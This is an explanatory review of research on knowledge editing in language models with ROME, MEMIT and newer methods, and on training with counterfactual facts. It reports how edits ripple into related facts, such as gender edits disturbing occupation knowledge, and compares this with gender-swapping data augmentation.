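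Training on false answers can also affect subjects that nobody meant to change. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested models on HaluEval, a general benchmark for made-up statements. After training on false answers about the subject to be forgotten, the models made up substantially more statements on unrelated tasks. This side effect was larger, relative to how much the models forgot, than with any other type of method compared. The proposed explanation is that repeated training on false answers teaches a general tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. Unlike a corpus with text deleted, a rewritten corpus also gives the model false examples to imitate, but they are mixed with far more true text than in these experiments, so the effect may be much weaker.

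## Side effects of changing facts inside a model

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model by altering its weights. It is meant to correct outdated or wrong answers, but many experiments insert a false fact because it is then easy to tell whether the edit worked. Researchers know which fact they changed, so they can check what else changed with it. By contrast, when a program swaps gendered words throughout Wikipedia, thousands of statements change at once, and nobody can trace a wrong answer to a particular sentence.

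### How ROME and MEMIT work

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the part of GPT-2 XL that supplies a fact, by running the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ____":

1. In a normal run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal activity.
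2. In another run, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore the recorded activity at one word position in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the model depends on that spot for the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single spot in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Near that spot, the feed-forward modules, which process each word position separately, mattered much more than attention, which moves information between positions.

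ROME therefore treats a weight matrix W in one feed-forward module as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk, the value, represents what the model has learned about it. To change a fact, the program computes the subject's key k\*, averaged over short random texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer while barely changing how it continues "[subject] is a". Finally, it changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

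new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it limits the disturbance to other keys. The formula also shows where to expect side effects. For any other key k, the module's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction on the right is 1 for the edited subject, so a subject with a similar key receives part of the same change. The key represents the subject, not the question, so the new value affects every question about that subject. An edit to a person's gender can therefore disturb the model's knowledge of that person's profession or birthplace, and the search for v\* includes no specific protection for those facts.

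In a test with false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for every original prompt and for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it gave the old answer the higher probability in 75.4 percent of cases, down from 78.1 percent before editing. But when Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that he was known for "inventing the first vaccine", a medical achievement that the edit had not specified.

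MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends the method to thousands of facts at once. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it spreads each change over layers 3 to 8. It first calculates the activity layer 8 would need to produce the new answer. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time, and its accuracy on randomly chosen other facts had fallen only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. According to the ROME paper, a random sample is not a sensitive test, because the damage is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

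### If Queen Victoria had been a man

If someone edits a model's facts so that Queen Victoria was a man, some other facts must also change to avoid contradicting the edit. The table compares these required changes with what an ordinary word list does to the same statements, if the program neither exempts named people nor swaps first names.

| Original statement | If Victoria was a man | After a word-list swap |
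| --- | --- | --- |
| Victoria was queen. | Victoria was king. | Victoria was king. |
| Her husband was Albert. | He had a wife, since British law did not recognise marriages between men. | His wife was Albert. |
| She gave birth to nine children. | Someone else gave birth to them. | He gave birth to nine children. |
| Hanover's crown went to Ernest Augustus in 1837. | It went to Victoria. | No change |
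| Victoria was born at Kensington Palace. | No change | No change |

The Hanover row concerns a crown that Victoria could not inherit. British kings had also ruled Hanover, but its law did not let a woman inherit while a male heir was alive, so the crown went to her uncle. The program leaves the statement in this row unchanged because it contains no gendered word. If a text adds that Hanover's law preferred men, the swap changes this to a preference for women, which would explain why a King Victoria did not inherit but misstates the law.

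The swap changes some linked facts that a single edit would miss. It turns "queen" into "king" and "Edward VII's mother" into "Edward VII's father" wherever they occur. ROME's changes work in only one direction, so an edit keyed to Victoria's name may not affect a question that starts from Edward VII. But the swap leaves the facts about Albert, the births and Hanover inconsistent with the new gender, as an edit might. Swapping first names too would give Albert a woman's name but leave the other two problems.

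### Linked facts that fail to update

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such links in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, her other children should become that person's siblings. The researchers used Wikidata to generate several thousand edits and their consequences. They counted only successful edits and only questions that depended on facts the model already knew. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of edits.

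| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A logical consequence | A new mother means new siblings. | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A fact about the new answer | What is the new sibling's profession? | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The edited fact, reached through something else | Who are the siblings of the record label's founder? | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Another fact about the same subject | The date of birth should stay the same. | 37.6% | 39.1% |

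The last row is the most worrying for anyone who edits a person's gender in a model. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, and the edit should not have changed its answers, but it then got more than 60 percent wrong. This fits the formula for ROME, in which a new value affects everything the model retrieves about a subject.

Famous subjects were harder to edit consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences of an edit was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on them. In a sample of 200 failures by the edited LLaMA, 45 percent were replies such as "unknown", 20.5 percent were the old answer, and the rest were wrong or unrelated. Tian and Rizoiu saw similar errors after training models on false capitals.

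Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. The model could often work out the consequences of a fact in its prompt, so ROME's poor results came largely from how it had stored the fact.

Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested more demanding reasoning in *Propagation and Pitfalls*. Their benchmark, ReCoE, has 5,037 questions of six kinds: finding the largest item, comparing, sorting, counting, adding and subtracting. One question asks whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The researchers swapped the facts about the two teams, so a model that uses the new facts should name the Penguins. They compared three ways of supplying the new facts to a seven-billion-parameter model, which they let reason step by step.

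| How the model received the new facts | Answers that changed as they should | Reasoning that supported the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the prompt | 31.3% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on sentences stating them | 14.0% | 81.4% |
| MEMIT | 2.8% | 15.1% |

Before any change, the model's reasoning supported its answer in 87.4 percent of cases. After MEMIT, the model often produced nonsense. After fine-tuning, it could still reason but rarely recalled the new facts when the reasoning required them. ReCoE was a hard test for MEMIT because many of its facts don't fit the simple pattern of subject, relation and answer that the method was designed for.

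### Editing gender and other personal facts

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) came closest to studying gender swapping in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. They made 3,516 edits to facts about people's gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace or native language, and then tested other facts about the same person and the same fact about other people. The table shows how often GPT-J ranked the right answer first before and after editing. MEND is an editing method that uses a separate trained network to calculate the change to the weights.

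| Fact edited | Fact tested | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Field of work | 24% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| Birthplace | Field of work | 22% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Field of work | Gender | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

After a gender edit with MEMIT, the model lost about 70 percent of its accuracy on the person's field of work. It lost 45 percent after birthplace edits and 28 percent after citizenship edits. Any edit to a person can disturb the person's other facts, but the larger loss after gender edits suggests that gender and occupation are especially closely connected inside the model. That agrees with Veloso and Schütze's finding that models use much of the same machinery for factual gender and for occupational stereotypes. MEMIT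 gender edits also lowered accuracy on field of work by more than 30 points in Llama 2 and two Mistral models, but by only 6 points in the chat version of Llama 2.

To test whether an edit affected facts about other people, Halevy and colleagues changed, for example, one man's native language from Dutch to English and checked whether the model still preferred English for Barack Obama. They conclude that edited models were especially likely to lose facts about Asian, African and Middle Eastern people. Citizenship edits made with MEND left GPT-J less confident about Black citizens of African countries and East Asian citizens of Asian ones. The effect was smaller for citizens of North American countries, whatever their race. The researchers suspect that the training data contained more about North Americans, which made those facts harder to disrupt.

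The pattern varied by method. Fine-tuning reduced confidence most for North Americans and Europeans when the edits concerned language or birthplace, and Western Europe was among the three worst-affected regions with MEMIT. MEMIT reduced confidence in only a third of the combinations of racial group and property, even in the worst-affected model.

The researchers also had three people compare 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. After gender edits, mostly from male to female, the texts were significantly more sexist. One described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat". A multiple-choice test would miss an error like this, because no list of linked facts would include it.

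Model editing can also target stereotypes directly. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited Llama 2 to prefer a less stereotyped sentence to a stereotyped one. A single ROME edit left 97.4 percent of the answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. But the model preferred reworded versions of the less stereotyped sentence to the stereotyped ones only about 5 percent of the time, so the edit had changed its response to a sentence more than it had changed the stereotype. Knowledge also declined noticeably after more than 32 edits in a row. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J steadily lost neighbouring facts as MEMIT made 2,000 edits one at a time.

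### Newer editing methods

Newer methods have reduced these side effects but not eliminated them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of these methods on 839 edits to popular subjects from Cohen and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives selected results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

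| Method | Edit succeeded | Logical consequences correct | Other facts about the subject preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME (2022) | 96.3% | 53.8% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT (2022) | 95.2% | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| AlphaEdit (2025) | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| SAKE (2025) | 99.1% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| JNO (2026) | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

AlphaEdit allows only changes that have no effect on a sample of stored keys. Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, starts with a list of linked facts to update and a list of facts to preserve. It plans all the updates together, and keeps a change small if its key resembles that of a fact to preserve. It also rejects an edit if the plan looks likely to fail, and it rejected 3.7 percent of requests for this reason.

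Even JNO got more than a quarter of both kinds of fact wrong. The researchers also gave all ten methods the linked facts as additional edits, and a program that swaps words has no such list. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with those from 2023, and they don't show that a model can work out the consequences of one changed fact by itself.

Whether newer editing methods appear to cause fewer side effects also depends on the measure. In a separate analysis with GPT-J, AlphaEdit changed 71.2 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 65.9 percent for ROME, an older method.

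Two studies from 2025 question whether the edits work as well as reported. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that advanced methods succeeded only 38.5 percent of the time on average in realistic question answering, far below earlier results. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tested edits with negated statements and fact-checking questions, and found that even the best methods often relied on shortcuts. For example, a model that has only learned to produce "male" after Victoria's name might also complete "Victoria was not" with "male".

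### Changing a fact with training text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, used a method closer to rewriting. They fine-tuned four models released in 2026, with up to 31 billion parameters, on text that replaced true facts with false ones, such as Lyon being the capital of France. For each false fact, the text contained 150 questions and answers that stated it and 500 about other things. They then tested each model on facts it had previously answered correctly that were one to five links away from the changed fact in a network of 432,562 facts.

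About 36 percent of these answers became wrong. Answers that many facts share, such as Paris, perhaps, were more vulnerable than rare ones. This finding complicates the idea that well-known facts are the best protected from swapped text. But the finding and the idea can both be right, because Zhang and colleagues measured how many facts share an answer, not how often the training text had stated each fact.

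Much of this damage may have little to do with links between facts. In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9 percent of answers one link away from a changed fact became wrong, but so did 74.6 percent of those five links away. In another, the researchers trained models on 100 false facts at once and tested them on questions about different people and things. Qwen lost 89.7 percent of its correct answers, while the larger Gemma 4 lost only 9.3 percent. This difference suggests that the training disrupted Qwen's answers in general. The researchers did not train a matched control on true facts.

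When the researchers penalised Qwen for changing its responses to 100 questions with popular answers, the 89.7 percent loss fell to 41.4 percent. A corpus with swapped terms still contains much unaltered text, which could have a similar protective effect.

### Limits of the comparison with rewriting

ROME and MEMIT edit a fact with one sharp change aimed directly at a new answer, which ROME makes to a single layer and MEMIT to a few. Training on rewritten text usually makes many small adjustments across the whole model, interspersed with training on other subjects. With two-sided CDA, half of the sentences about Victoria also train the model towards the true answer. Rewriting may therefore do much less damage per fact, but it alters far more facts, and none of these experiments measures the damage from both methods on a common scale.

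The damage can also depend on the editing method. In ReCoE, inserting false facts with MEMIT destroyed the model's reasoning, while training the model on sentences containing the same facts left its reasoning mostly intact. In GPT-J, editing the model's facts about people's gender lowered its accuracy on their field of work by 7 points with fine-tuning and 17 points with MEMIT.

An edit also contradicts what a finished model has already learned about a person. A model trained from scratch on one-sided swapped text has not already learned that Victoria was a queen. It learns "king", "his" and "father" together, so its account of her might be more consistent than an edited model's, though it would still be wrong and conflict with the facts about Albert and Hanover.

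The editing experiments are more useful as a guide to what to test. When a program has swapped people's genders in the training text, researchers could ask the trained model and a matched control about those people's titles, spouses, professions and offices held, and score each kind of fact separately.
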